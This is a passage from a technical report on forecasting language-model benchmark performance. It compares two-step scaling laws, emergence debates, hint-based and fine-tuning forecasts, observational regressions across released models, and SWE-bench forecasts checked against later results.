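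For the first step, the team fitted the Chinchilla formula to task loss. For the second, they fitted a curve to about 1,400 pairs of loss and accuracy, most of them from checkpoints saved during the small runs. They also added an artificial point with zero loss and 100% accuracy to keep the curve sensible on tasks where the small models did badly.

The forecasts were off by an average of 3.8 percentage points for the smaller target and 4.2 for the larger one. The errors varied widely between benchmarks. The table gives each error as a share of the model's actual score.

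| Benchmark | Error, 7-billion model | Error, 13-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 1.0% | 1.1% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 1.4% | 2.5% |
| Social IQa (social situations) | 2.0% | 2.7% |
| CommonsenseQA | 4.2% | 4.7% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 9.4% | 11.4% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 10.6% | 7.8% |
| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 16.9% | 17.5% |

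ARC Challenge, the benchmark in Meta's successful forecast, had the worst results here. Most of the error came from the first step, which predicted too high a task loss and so too low an accuracy. Replacing task loss with ordinary loss on C4 web text cut the error for the 7-billion-parameter model on ARC Challenge from 16.9% to 1.4%, but raised the error for the 13-billion-parameter model on MMLU from 0.7% to 5.0%. A forecaster has to choose which loss to use for each benchmark before the large model exists to show which one predicts better.

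Variation in a small model's task loss gives some warning of a bad forecast. Bhagia and colleagues measured how much the task loss of a model with about a billion parameters varied over its last ten checkpoints. Benchmarks with more variation tended to have larger forecast errors for the 7-billion-parameter model, with a correlation of 0.82. They had already left two noisy benchmarks, BoolQ and Winogrande, out of the main eight, so the average errors are for tasks chosen partly for being predictable.

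### GPT-4's coding score and a reversed trend

OpenAI forecast one of GPT-4's abilities without using loss as a middle step. HumanEval is a set of problems that each ask for a short program in Python, and a model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that work. OpenAI fitted this formula to models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute:

−(average of log pass rate) = αC^−k

C is compute, and α and k are positive constants. The company registered its predictions before training finished, using only information from before the run. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. The report shows the forecast for the third-easiest group, which was very accurate. The forecasts for the other groups were almost as good, except for the easiest group, on which GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

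Averaging the logarithms of the pass rates shows progress even in a model that almost always fails, because a rise from 1% to 2% on a problem counts as much as a rise from 50% to 100%. But two models with the same average log pass rate can have different average pass rates. Suppose model A passes each of two problems half the time, while model B always passes the first and passes the second a quarter of the time. Their average log pass rates are equal, but A's average pass rate is 50% and B's is 62.5%.

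The method also works only if every small model solves every problem at least once, given enough attempts. OpenAI was therefore forecasting how reliably GPT-4 would solve problems that much weaker models could already solve occasionally. That is easier than forecasting when a model will first be able to do something.

On a task called Hindsight Neglect, extending the trend would have given the wrong forecast. The task is to judge whether someone was right to take a bet. A bet with a 90% chance of winning $100 and a 10% chance of losing $50 is worth taking, even if the person happens to lose, because its expected value is a gain of $85. As *Agentic Large Language Models* explains, the prompt begins with solved examples in which good bets always won and bad bets always lost. A model can learn from these to judge a bet by its outcome, and it will then fail on the test question, where the outcome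 and the expected value disagree.

Among earlier models, the larger ones did worse on this task, a pattern researchers call inverse scaling. GPT-4 reversed this trend. A forecaster using a curve fitted to the smaller models, however closely it fit, would have predicted a further decline. OpenAI gave performance on the task as an example of a capability that remained hard to predict.

### Why accuracy is less predictable than loss

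*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) looks for the step where a predictable loss becomes an unpredictable score. Using individual questions from 12 multiple-choice benchmarks and five model families, it measures how strongly each intermediate quantity between the loss and the score correlates with compute.

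The calculation starts with the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, out of everything it could write next. Undoing the logarithm gives the probability. The researcher then divides this by the combined probability of all the options on offer to get the correct answer's share. The model scores a point if the correct answer has the largest share.

Three models of increasing size might give these probabilities to the four options of one question, with the rest of the probability going to other words:

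| Model | Correct answer | Three wrong answers | Loss on the correct answer | Correct answer's share of the four | Scores a point? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 4% | 3%, 2%, 1% | 3.22 | 40% | Yes |
| Medium | 10% | 12%, 2%, 1% | 2.30 | 40% | No |
| Large | 30% | 20%, 5%, 5% | 1.20 | 50% | Yes |

The loss on the correct answer falls steadily from model to model. But the medium model gives one wrong answer a higher probability than the correct one, perhaps because it has learned that the wrong answer sounds plausible, so it misses a question that the small model got right. Nobody could predict this from the correct answer's probability alone.

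Schaeffer and colleagues found that on ARC Challenge, the log-probability of the correct answer had a correlation above 0.75 with compute for about 90% of the questions. Converting log-probabilities to probabilities did not change the ranking of the models. When they divided the probability of the correct answer by the combined probability of the answer options, only about 40% of the questions had a correlation that high. Scoring each answer as simply right or wrong reduced the correlations further. The other benchmarks showed a similar pattern.

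Averaging over many questions does not remove the problem, because a shift of probability between two wrong answers matters only if one of them is close to overtaking the correct one. The shifts can also be large. For a given probability on the correct answer, the probability on the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude.

Schaeffer and colleagues suggest forecasting the probability of each wrong answer to each question, but leave open whether anyone can do so accurately. Bhagia and colleagues tried a simpler approach in their ladder work, replacing task loss with a measure that accounts for wrong answers. This reduced the forecast error for the 13-billion-parameter model from 11.4% to 6.2% on ARC Easy, but raised it from 0.7% to 20.2% on MMLU.

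### The dispute over emergence

Emergent abilities, on which scores rise suddenly as models get larger, are the hardest to forecast. Wei and others drew attention to them under that name in 2022. If the sudden rise is real, a developer could train a series of small models and see no sign of an ability that its next, larger model will have.

In 2023 Schaeffer and others replied that the jumps came from the researchers' choice of metric. Suppose a problem's answer is ten tokens long and a model gets a point only if all ten are right. If it gets each token right half the time, independently of the others, it solves the problem about 0.1% of the time. At 80% per token it solves 11%, at 90% it solves 35%, and at 95% it solves 60%. The model's per-token accuracy can improve steadily while its score stays near zero and then rises sharply. On this view, a smoother metric, such as the probability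 of the correct answer, would show the earlier progress too.

The argument explains some jumps but not all. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) scored models on MMLU and CommonsenseQA with a probability-based metric and still found that performance stayed flat before improving. Schaeffer and colleagues themselves later found that the Brier score, a smoother measure earlier researchers had recommended, did not restore the correlation with compute that multiple-choice scoring loses. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), an overview of such research, well-chosen metrics reduce the irregularity but do not eliminate it.

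A smooth metric may also be the wrong thing to forecast. A program with one faulty line may not run, and someone worried about malicious software wants to know when a model's programs will work. A forecast of the probability per token helps only if the forecaster can convert it into a success rate, and the curve for the success rate still has a steep part.

The question format can also determine whether a jump appears. Bhagia and colleagues scored the OLMo models by comparing the probabilities of the full answers, and saw improvement across a wide range of sizes. They avoided the more usual format, in which the model sees all the options and replies with a letter, because models could not use it until they had several billion parameters. Part of a jump on a letter-format test may therefore reflect a new ability to match answers to letters rather than new knowledge of the subject.

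Other researchers, including Du and colleagues in 2024, have found that models of different sizes begin to improve on a task once their pretraining loss falls below a certain value. This makes these jumps more regular, but it doesn't explain why the value differs between tasks or how to find it before a model crosses it.

### Forecasting an ability before it appears

Snell and colleagues tried to predict that threshold. They noticed that fine-tuning on examples of a task makes the ability appear in weaker models, and that more examples make it appear in even weaker ones. A forecaster can measure how the threshold moves as the number of examples shrinks, then estimate where it would be without fine-tuning.

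They modelled performance as a flat line that turns upwards once loss falls below a threshold E:

performance = A × max(E − loss, 0) + B

B is the score from guessing, and A is the slope after the threshold, E. The threshold depends on the number of fine-tuning examples, D, through a second formula, E(D) = k(log D)^α + c. The team fine-tuned many checkpoints on different amounts of data and fitted both formulas together. To predict the loss at which an untuned model should begin to improve, they then set D to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt.

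The researchers tested the method on OpenLLaMA, a family of openly available models, using four benchmarks: MMLU, CommonsenseQA, GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and CoLA (judging whether sentences are grammatical). They made the forecasts using only the 3-billion-parameter checkpoints, which had near-trivial scores on all four. They then used checkpoints with 7 and 13 billion parameters to find the loss at which each ability actually appeared. All four predictions were within 0.1 of that loss.

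To test how far ahead the method worked, the researchers removed the strongest of the 3-billion-parameter checkpoints and repeated the forecast. It still succeeded when the first model with the ability had used 4.3 times as much compute as the strongest remaining checkpoint on MMLU, 3.9 times on GSM8K, 2.3 times on CoLA and 1.9 times on CommonsenseQA. On GSM8K, the forecast also failed narrowly between two successes.

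Their standard for success, a forecast within 0.1 of the actual loss, was lenient. With the refitted Chinchilla constants, a difference of 0.1 in loss at around 10^22 FLOP corresponds to roughly an eightfold difference in compute. The conversion is only approximate because the data was different, but a forecast could meet the standard and still misplace the threshold by more than the fourfold lead. Many of the actual errors were well below 0.1.

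Snell and colleagues also made a forecast that they could not check. The three Llama 2 models, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, solved almost none of the difficult programming problems in the APPS benchmark, and the largest solved 0.16%. They predicted that the ability would appear at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion, if Meta kept the same training data. They note that their lead of about four times the compute is far short of the thousandfold lead in OpenAI's coding forecast, which concerned an ability that small models already had.

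*Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) uses a newer method. It gives weak models part of the solution to each problem as a hint, so that they score above zero, and studies how accuracy changes with the amount of help. In one version, the model sees the beginning of a worked solution. In another, it sees the whole solution with some words hidden. In a third, a stronger "teacher" model that has read the solution influences each token the weak model writes.

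They found that help and compute were roughly interchangeable. Both fit inside one S-shaped curve:

accuracy = S(β₁C + β₂H + β₃)

S is the S-shaped function, C is the logarithm of compute, H is the amount of help, and the three β constants come from the fit. The full formula also has a floor and a ceiling. The forecaster fits it to the small models at every level of help, then sets H to zero and C to the large model's compute.

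The main test used Delphi, an openly available series of models trained with 3 × 10^18 to 10^23 FLOP. Without help, the models scored close to zero on GSM8K up to about 10^22 FLOP. With half the words of the solution visible, every model from 9 × 10^18 FLOP upwards scored above 7%. A law fitted with the teacher method to models of at most 10^20 FLOP predicted the largest model's score of 25.9% to within 3 points, although that model used a thousand times as much compute. An ordinary curve fitted to the same models gave a prediction 13 points too low.

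The team also tested the two teacher-free versions on several families of post-trained models, using AIME (a mathematics competition) and Humanity's Last Exam (a set of very hard questions from many fields). Across all the tests, including Delphi's, hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3. Some of that gain comes from the ordinary method failing badly when it has only near-zero scores to work with. For one model that scored 12% on AIME, the ordinary method predicted almost 100%.

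The results are promising, but they come from models that already existed. Van Adrichem and colleagues left out of their main comparison any benchmark on which even the largest model in the family scored zero. The headline error is therefore little help in estimating how often the method would predict an ability that then failed to appear. When the team extrapolated beyond ten times the compute on Delphi, the hidden-word version's forecasts were well below the true score and the partial-solution version's were well above it. Their average did well because the errors cancelled, which may not happen elsewhere. The teacher version gave poor forecasts for the post-trained families. Even on Delphi, its accuracy depended on training several copies of most of the small models from different random starting points. With one copy at each budget, the mean error rose from 3.3 points to 10.2.

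All three versions also need problems with known, readable solutions. Researchers can supply these solutions for school mathematics, but doing so will be harder for tasks at the limit of what any model or person can do.

### How many tasks follow a predictable curve

Most of these studies chose a few benchmarks and looked for a curve that fitted them. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) instead sorted 46 tasks from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues according to how accuracy changed as loss fell. Accuracy improved smoothly along a simple curve on only 18 of them (39%). On the other 28, it got worse, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, showed no trend, or was too noisy to extrapolate.

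A task's category can depend on the experimental set-up. Ten tasks appeared in both Gadre and colleagues' study and the DataDecide study by Magnusson and colleagues, and three of them showed visibly different trends in the two. Accuracy on CommonsenseQA rose and fell in one study and followed a clean curve in the other. In DataDecide, BoolQ appeared to have no trend because the models covered too narrow a range of losses to show one. Results can also depend on the text used to measure loss. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, one training dataset looked better than another when Lourie and colleagues measured loss on web text, but worse when they measured it on computer code.

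The 39% figure depends on which tasks were tested and which kind of curve counted as predictable. Lourie and colleagues counted a task as predictable if accuracy followed a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss, and they counted sudden S-shaped rises as failures. The two-step method can predict some of those rises if the small models have already reached the rising part of the curve.

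A few months later a team at Apple reached a much more optimistic conclusion. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, dropped the loss step and fitted accuracy directly to compute:

−log Q = A / C^α

Q is accuracy, rescaled so that guessing counts as zero and a perfect score as one. A and α are constants for each benchmark. If Q is 30% at one compute budget and 40% at ten times that budget, the formula gives 50% at a hundred times and 59% at a thousand times.

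Krajewski and colleagues fitted the direct formula to runs of up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP and predicted the scores of models with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error over 12 benchmarks was 2.0 points, ranging from 0.5 on the science questions of SciQ to 5.6 on GSM8K. When they compared methods, the direct formula had an average error of 1.5 points, against 4.4 and 4.7 for two versions of the two-step method. The two-step curves often matched the small models more closely but predicted the large ones less accurately. Krajewski and colleagues attribute this to errors in the predicted loss, which grow when the second curve converts loss into accuracy.

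These findings are mostly compatible with those of Lourie and colleagues. The Apple team used one training recipe, one main data mixture and a fixed 20 tokens per parameter, and fitted the curve only to runs that scored at least five points above guessing. This design excluded many of the conditions under which Lourie and colleagues found irregular results. The team also acknowledges that composite tests can show jumps or reversals, and that forecasts become reliable only above a certain amount of compute, which differs by task. When the team trained models on C4 alone, performance on code and mathematics stayed at the level of guessing. A developer that keeps its methods fixed can expect a good short-range forecast for a familiar benchmark on which its small models already do fairly well, but it has much less reason to expect one for a task picked at random.

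All of the Apple team's models had also only been pretrained. Krajewski and colleagues warn that later fine-tuning can change the scores, and that predicting them may then require a different formula. Frontier developers now do extensive post-training before they release a model.

The studies disagree about whether forecasters should predict loss first and then accuracy. Bhagia and colleagues also tried predicting accuracy directly from model size and data, and their average error was more than 30 points, compared with about 4 for the two-step method. The studies may disagree largely because they extrapolated over different distances. The OLMo targets had about 80 and 200 times as much compute as the largest model in the ladder, while the Apple team never went beyond 6.7 times. The Apple team also used a different formula and discarded near-chance scores, which can badly distort a direct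 fit. Neither team compared the same two formulas at both distances, so a developer planning a run a hundred times larger than its small models has no strong evidence that the direct method would work.

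## Regressions across released models

An outsider who can't afford a series of small training runs can use models that others have already released. Developers and leaderboards publish scores for thousands of them, often with enough detail to estimate their training compute. The forecaster fits a curve to those scores against compute, release date or some measure of general ability, and extends it to future models.

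### Compute as the only predictor

Developers get very different results from the same amount of compute. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) collects scores for 77 openly available models, with compute estimates for most of them. BLOOM, a multilingual model with 176 billion parameters, used about 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP and scored 31% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. Qwen1.5-4B used about a seventh as much compute and scored 57%. Falcon 180B used 4.5 times as much compute as Llama 2 70B, and both scored 70%.

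David Owen's *How Predictable Is Language Model Benchmark Performance?* (2024) pooled models from different families. To make them more comparable, he replaced each model's compute with the smallest amount that would have reached the same loss under the Chinchilla formula. This adjustment matters most for small models trained on a lot of text. For example, a model with 20 billion parameters trained on 4.9 trillion tokens uses about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP. Under the formula with Epoch AI's refitted constants, a model with a better balance of parameters and tokens would reach the same loss with about 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP.

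Owen then related this adjusted compute to scores on BIG-Bench, a large and varied collection of tasks. According to Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), he found that compute could predict the aggregate score but not the scores on individual tasks. This is probably partly because errors on individual tasks cancel out in the aggregate. If the forecasts for 25 tasks were each off by about 15 points, independently of one another, their average would be off by only about 3 points. This averaging doesn't help predict whether the next model will be able to do one particular task.

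### A common scale of ability

Ruan and colleagues avoided comparing compute across model families. They assumed that families differ in how efficiently they turn compute into ability, but that models with the same abilities get similar scores on other tasks, whatever their family.

They began with a table of models and their scores on eight standard benchmarks, including MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval. They then used principal component analysis, a statistical method for condensing many related measurements into a few, to find the weighted sum of the scores that varied most from model to model. This sum, which they call PC-1, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation and works as a measure of general ability. Another component emphasised mathematics and coding, and a third mostly reflected programming. Together the three accounted for about 97% of the variation.

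Within each family, ability rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of compute:

S = θ log C + ν

S is an ability component and C is compute. The constants θ and ν differ between families, because they describe how efficiently a family uses its compute. To predict a harder task, the researchers fitted an S-shaped curve through models from all the families at once:

score = h × σ(β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ + α)

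Here σ is the S-shaped function, h is the highest possible score (nearly always 1), and the β constants give the weight of each ability for that task.

The result is easier to read in units of compute, so they converted each model's combined ability into the compute a Llama 2 model would have needed to match it. Suppose that Llama 2 models gain two units of ability for every tenfold increase in compute, and that a model from another family is one unit above a Llama 2 model trained with 10^23 FLOP. Its equivalent compute is 10^23.5, or about 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP, regardless of its actual training compute. A forecaster can calculate this form of effective compute from published scores alone.

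Ruan and colleagues tested the method by fitting it to 47 models with no more compute than Llama 2 7B, then predicting the scores of 30 larger ones. They chose tasks that earlier researchers had called emergent, such as unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. Ability predicted the larger models' scores much better than compute did. It also made the supposed jumps look smooth. A steep curve looks like a sudden jump when only five models are plotted on it, but dozens of models from different families fill in the gap.

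They also published their fitted formulas in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 models released in the meantime, including Llama 3.1 405B. The forecasts held up well. This test is better evidence than one on models that already existed, because nobody could have adjusted the formulas to fit the new models' results.

The method extended to agents, which are models that take many steps with tools to complete a task. Using only weaker models and no compute figure for GPT-4, it accurately predicted GPT-4's score on two collections of agent tasks, although the test sets contained just one or two models. Coding scores had a large weight in these predictions.

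To forecast a developer's next model with this method, though, someone must already have the model and test it, because the method predicts from the model's own scores on standard benchmarks. Ruan and colleagues added a clarification to this effect two months after publication. A forecaster could instead extend the trend between compute and ability within a model family, but Pimpale and colleagues point out that this leaves out improvements in developers' methods from one family to the next, and so would give forecasts that are too low.

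### Six ways to forecast the best model

Pimpale and colleagues, working with Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, compared six methods for forecasting the performance of frontier models rather than average ones. Two predict a benchmark score directly from either compute or release date. The other four first predict a measure of general ability, either PC-1 or Elo, then convert it into a benchmark score with an S-shaped curve. Elo is a rating that the website Chatbot Arena calculates from users' votes between pairs of answers.

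They tested the methods on 38 models and six benchmarks, including GPQA (graduate-level science questions), MATH Lvl 5 (hard competition mathematics) and MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU). They sorted the models into four groups by release date, then fitted each method to the first group to predict the second, to the first two to predict the third, and so on. The table gives the typical error for frontier models in percentage points, with large misses weighted more heavily.

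| Route to the score | From compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Release date gave better forecasts than compute on both indirect routes, probably because it reflects improvements in methods as well as growth in compute. This is convenient for outsiders, who always know when a model came out. The ranking is shaky, however, because few of the 38 models were at the frontier when they were released. Some of the test periods were also only two months long, so the results give little indication of how large the errors would be a year ahead.

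The team then used release date and Elo to forecast scores on three agent benchmarks. They didn't use PC-1, despite its smaller error, because it requires several benchmark scores for every model. SWE-bench Verified is a human-checked subset of SWE-bench, with 500 problems from real software projects. Cybench covers cybersecurity. RE-Bench covers machine-learning research, and a score of 1 on it represents the level of human experts.

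An agent's score depends heavily on its scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and manages its attempts. With the team's simple scaffold, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified. The best public scaffold known to use the same model reached 62%. The team therefore made separate forecasts for low elicitation (a simple scaffold) and high elicitation (the best published results).

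| Benchmark | January 2026, low elicitation | January 2026, high elicitation | Later milestone (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 90% in March 2026 with high elicitation (October 2025 to September 2027) |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 90% in December 2026 with high elicitation (April 2026 to April 2029) |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | none | 1.0 in December 2026 with low elicitation (August 2025 to May 2033) |

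The RE-Bench forecast rested on scores for only eight models, which helps to explain an interval of nearly eight years.

### The SWE-bench forecast against the outcome

The high-elicitation forecast was close. There's AI For That's *SWE-bench Verified*, which compiles published results, shows Claude Opus 4.5 leading by January 2026 with 80.9%, a score Anthropic reported itself. The forecast, made eleven months earlier, was about 6 points too high. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 87.6% in April. Inside Job's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), another compilation, lists Claude Mythos Preview at 93.9% that month, though Anthropic had not made the model generally available. Whether or not Mythos Preview counts, models reached the 90% milestone well inside the predicted interval and probably within weeks of its central date.

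The low-elicitation forecast was far too low. Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-Bench Verified (SWE-Agent Metrics)* reports 77.8% for Claude Opus 4.5 with mini-SWE-agent, a scaffold that offers little more than a command line, which is 24 points above the forecast. The team did not expect a simple scaffold to reach 90% until January 2028, but Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) lists Claude Opus 5 at 97.0% with mini-SWE-agent by 1 September 2026.

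The forecasters had fitted their curves almost entirely to models from before OpenAI's o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering. A good scaffold made a very large difference to those older models. Since then, developers have used RL to train models to plan, use tools and check their own work, much of which elaborate scaffolds used to supply. For Opus 4.5, the gap between the simple scaffold and the best reported score was only about 3 points. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) had warned that the shift to reasoning models could make even the high-elicitation forecasts too low. The forecast for the simple scaffold did turn out too low, but the high-elicitation forecast for January was too high.

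Scaffolds still affect scores on some benchmarks. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* compares a bare terminal with OpenAI's own coding tool on SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified. The tool added about 25 points for GPT-5 and 4 for the later GPT-5.4, but 12 for the small version of GPT-5.4. Epoch AI's scores on SWE-bench Verified rose significantly in February 2026, when it re-evaluated key models with an upgraded scaffold, test environments and token limits. A forecast of a benchmark score therefore depends on assumptions about how the test will be run.

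The benchmark has since lost credibility. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them had faulty tests that reject correct solutions, and OpenAI found that frontier models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training. Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed" that September. Since 59.4% of 138 is 82 problems, or about 16% of the full set, a model that wrote only correct solutions and had no knowledge of the tests might struggle to score much above the mid-80s. Pimpale and colleagues forecast the published score well, but its last 10 or 15 points may not measure software engineering skill.

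### The best score for a given amount of compute

In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimated the 98th percentile of scores at a given level of pretraining compute, which only one model in fifty exceeds. They chose this percentile because a company with a fixed budget has little use for the average, which includes many badly post-trained models, and the single best score may be an outlier.

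They used about 5,000 models from public leaderboards, matching each post-trained model's score with the pretraining compute of the base model underneath it. The curve they fitted is a familiar shape:

attainable score = floor + rise × σ(a + b log₁₀ C)

An ordinary regression penalises errors above and below the line equally, so the line runs through the middle of the points. Zhang and colleagues weighted each point of error 49 times as heavily when a model scored above the curve as when it scored below. This pushes the curve upwards until about 2% of the models remain above it.

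For a budget of 10^24 FLOP, the estimated attainable scores were 83% on IFEval (following instructions), 70% on BBH (difficult reasoning tasks), 56% on MMLU-Pro, 54% on MATH Lvl 5, 54% on MUSR (reasoning about long stories) and 42% on GPQA.

To see whether the boundary lasts, they divided the leaderboard models into four periods ending in March 2025, fitted the curve to one period and tested it on the next. On BBH, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MUSR, the share of new models under the old curve stayed within 2 points of the intended 98%. A curve drawn far too high would also pass this check, because 100% of models would fall under it. But the penalty used to fit the curve, which responds when the curve is too high, also stayed stable on those four tasks.

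The main exception was mathematics, where newer models beat the old boundary on MATH Lvl 5 more often than expected. They also did so on IFEval, to a lesser extent. When Zhang and colleagues evaluated another 2,400 models, released up to March 2026, mathematics was again the main exception. In a separate analysis by model size and date, the attainable score for a model with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end on MATH Lvl 5, and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro.

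Post-training probably explains most of this pattern. Base models were already close to the boundary on MMLU-Pro, which depends on knowledge acquired in pretraining, but far below it on mathematics and instruction-following. Better post-training has more room to raise scores on those two. Forecasters can therefore trust last year's boundary somewhat for knowledge tests, but very little for skills that developers are currently working hard to teach.

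Compute improves the forecast only modestly. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the curve with a flat line that ignored compute, the average coverage error in the next period rose from 2.2 to 3.6 percentage points. They also restricted those tests to amounts of compute that the earlier period already covered. Their results show that the curve is stable over a few months among open models of familiar size, but not that it can be extended to a frontier run larger than any before it.

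### Trend lines as a baseline

The simplest regression leaves out compute and fits the best score so far against date. A more elaborate forecast should at least beat it.

In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the highest ECI had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was then at 166 or 167, depending on the edition of Epoch AI's table, so continuing the trend gives about 181 in September 2027. Extrapolating this way has worked well recently. An earlier Epoch AI estimate, from data up to December 2025, was about 15 points a year. Starting from GPT-5's 150 in August 2025, that rate gives 166 in September 2026, although the estimate's data already covered the first four of those thirteen months.

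Existing tests leave little room above today's scores. On Epoch AI's fitted curves, a rise from 167 to 181 raises a model's score from 85% to 95% on WeirdML and from 99% to almost 100% on ARC-AGI. A model at 181 could presumably do things that today's models can't, but neither score would show what they are.

The time horizon has more room to grow, but forecasters disagree about how fast it is growing. In January 2026 METR estimated the doubling time of the 50% horizon at 89 days for models since 2024 and about 196 days for the whole series since 2019. A correction in March reduced recent models' horizons by up to 20%. In May the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months for the 80% horizon. METR's most recent addition that month, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, had a horizon of at least 16 hours, but this is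 a lower bound and can't be used as a point on a trend line. The table therefore starts from Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February 2026 and applies each doubling time for eighteen months.

| Assumed doubling time | 50% horizon in August 2027 | In 40-hour working weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | about 860 hours | 21 |
| 4.2 months | about 230 hours | 6 |
| 196 days | about 80 hours | 2 |

The choice of which past models to include changes an eighteen-month forecast by a factor of ten. Uncertainty in Opus 4.6's own horizon adds to this.

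Both trends describe whichever developer is ahead. A single company's models improve in steps, with each release, and the trend lines don't account for the size of its next training run, the data it has or any launch it has postponed. Developers also have different strengths. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) regresses GPQA scores on SWE-bench Verified scores for 34 models. Google's models scored on average 5.5 points higher on GPQA than their coding scores implied, and Anthropic's 6.9 points lower. For a new model with 80% on SWE-bench Verified, the fitted line predicts 87% on GPQA, give or take 16 points. Since scores can't exceed 100%, that range excludes only scores below 71%.

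### Missing compute, worn-out tests and new methods

Outsiders can no longer fit capability against compute for most frontier models. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) examined the public record for 62 models and found both a compute estimate and a METR time horizon for only seven. All 35 open models had compute estimates, but METR had not published a time horizon for any of them. METR had measured 26 of the 27 closed models, but 19 of the 27 had no compute estimate, including every closed model in the sample from 2026. Costa chose the sample and does not present it as a complete count, but the selection is unlikely to explain the pattern. Companies that keep their models closed also tend to keep their compute secret, and METR tests those companies' models.

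Most published scores for frontier models come from their developers, and *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* puts the delay before independent checks at weeks to months. SWE-bench's maintainers tested a full set of current models themselves in February 2026. Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, thought this notable because the results did not come from the labs.

Benchmarks also saturate before enough scores accumulate to establish a trend. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) lists the best-known milestones. The score on GLUE, an early set of language tasks, rose from 80.5 to 88.5 in the nine months to July 2019. Three months later, a model reached 90.3 on SuperGLUE, the harder test meant to replace GLUE. MMLU lasted longer, with scores rising from 43.9% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 88.7% for GPT-4o in 2024.

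A replacement benchmark can also show larger gains than the old one for the same models. Costa compared seven models that METR had measured on both the old and new versions of its time-horizon tasks. A doubling on the old version corresponded to a 2.3-fold increase on the new one, so a forecaster who joined the two series could mistake the change of test for faster progress. The estimate is rough because it rests on only seven models, and the true difference in scale could be close to zero.

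Developers can raise a score by training on material that resembles the test, which would make scores depart from the trend without a matching gain in ability. Zhang and colleagues looked for this in AIME 2025, a mathematics competition held in February of that year. If developers had trained on its problems, models released after the competition should do better on it than their scores on an older mathematics test would suggest. Across 90 models they did slightly better, but the difference could be due to chance. OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified and found clearer signs of exposure, so forecasters have to check each benchmark separately.

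A new training method causes larger errors than any of these, because it changes the relation the regression estimated. Epoch AI calculated that the top ECI rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, which implies an earlier pace of roughly 8 points a year. Extending that pace from GPT-4's 126 in March 2023 gives about 153 for September 2026. The actual figure was about 13 points higher, which is nearly a year's progress at the newer rate. A forecaster could not have foreseen the change from the scores of models released before April 2024, and would have needed scores from several models trained in the new way to estimate the new slope.

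## Extrapolating an unfinished training run

A large training run can take months, and the developer can test the model at any point along the way. These tests give more direct evidence than regressions across released models, since they measure the next model itself. But checkpoints are easy to misread, because a half-trained model differs from the finished one in more than overall ability, and some of what users will notice comes from stages of training that haven't begun.

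### Why a checkpoint understates the finished model

Loss falls steeply at the start of pretraining and then more and more slowly. A high learning rate moves the parameters a long way at each step, which makes fast progress but also causes them to overshoot and jump around a good setting instead of settling into it. Developers therefore lower the rate towards the end of the run, a step called annealing. The parameters then settle and the loss drops further over a fairly short stretch, so a checkpoint saved before annealing doesn't reflect that drop.

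*Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports that annealing lowered the loss of its models by a nearly constant 2.45%, or about 0.05 at a loss of 2. According to Epoch AI's refit of the Chinchilla formula, using ten times Chinchilla's compute would lower the loss by roughly the same amount.

The remaining training data may lower the loss by less than annealing does. For a model of Chinchilla's size, the refitted formula predicts that a finished run would reach a loss of 2.02 with 350 billion tokens, 2.00 with 700 billion and 1.97 with 1.4 trillion. The second half of the data therefore lowers the loss by only about 0.02. A forecaster who extends the loss curve to the last token but omits annealing could make a larger error than one who ignores half the data. This comparison is rough because the 2.45% gain from annealing comes from diffusion models, and ordinary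 models may gain more or less.

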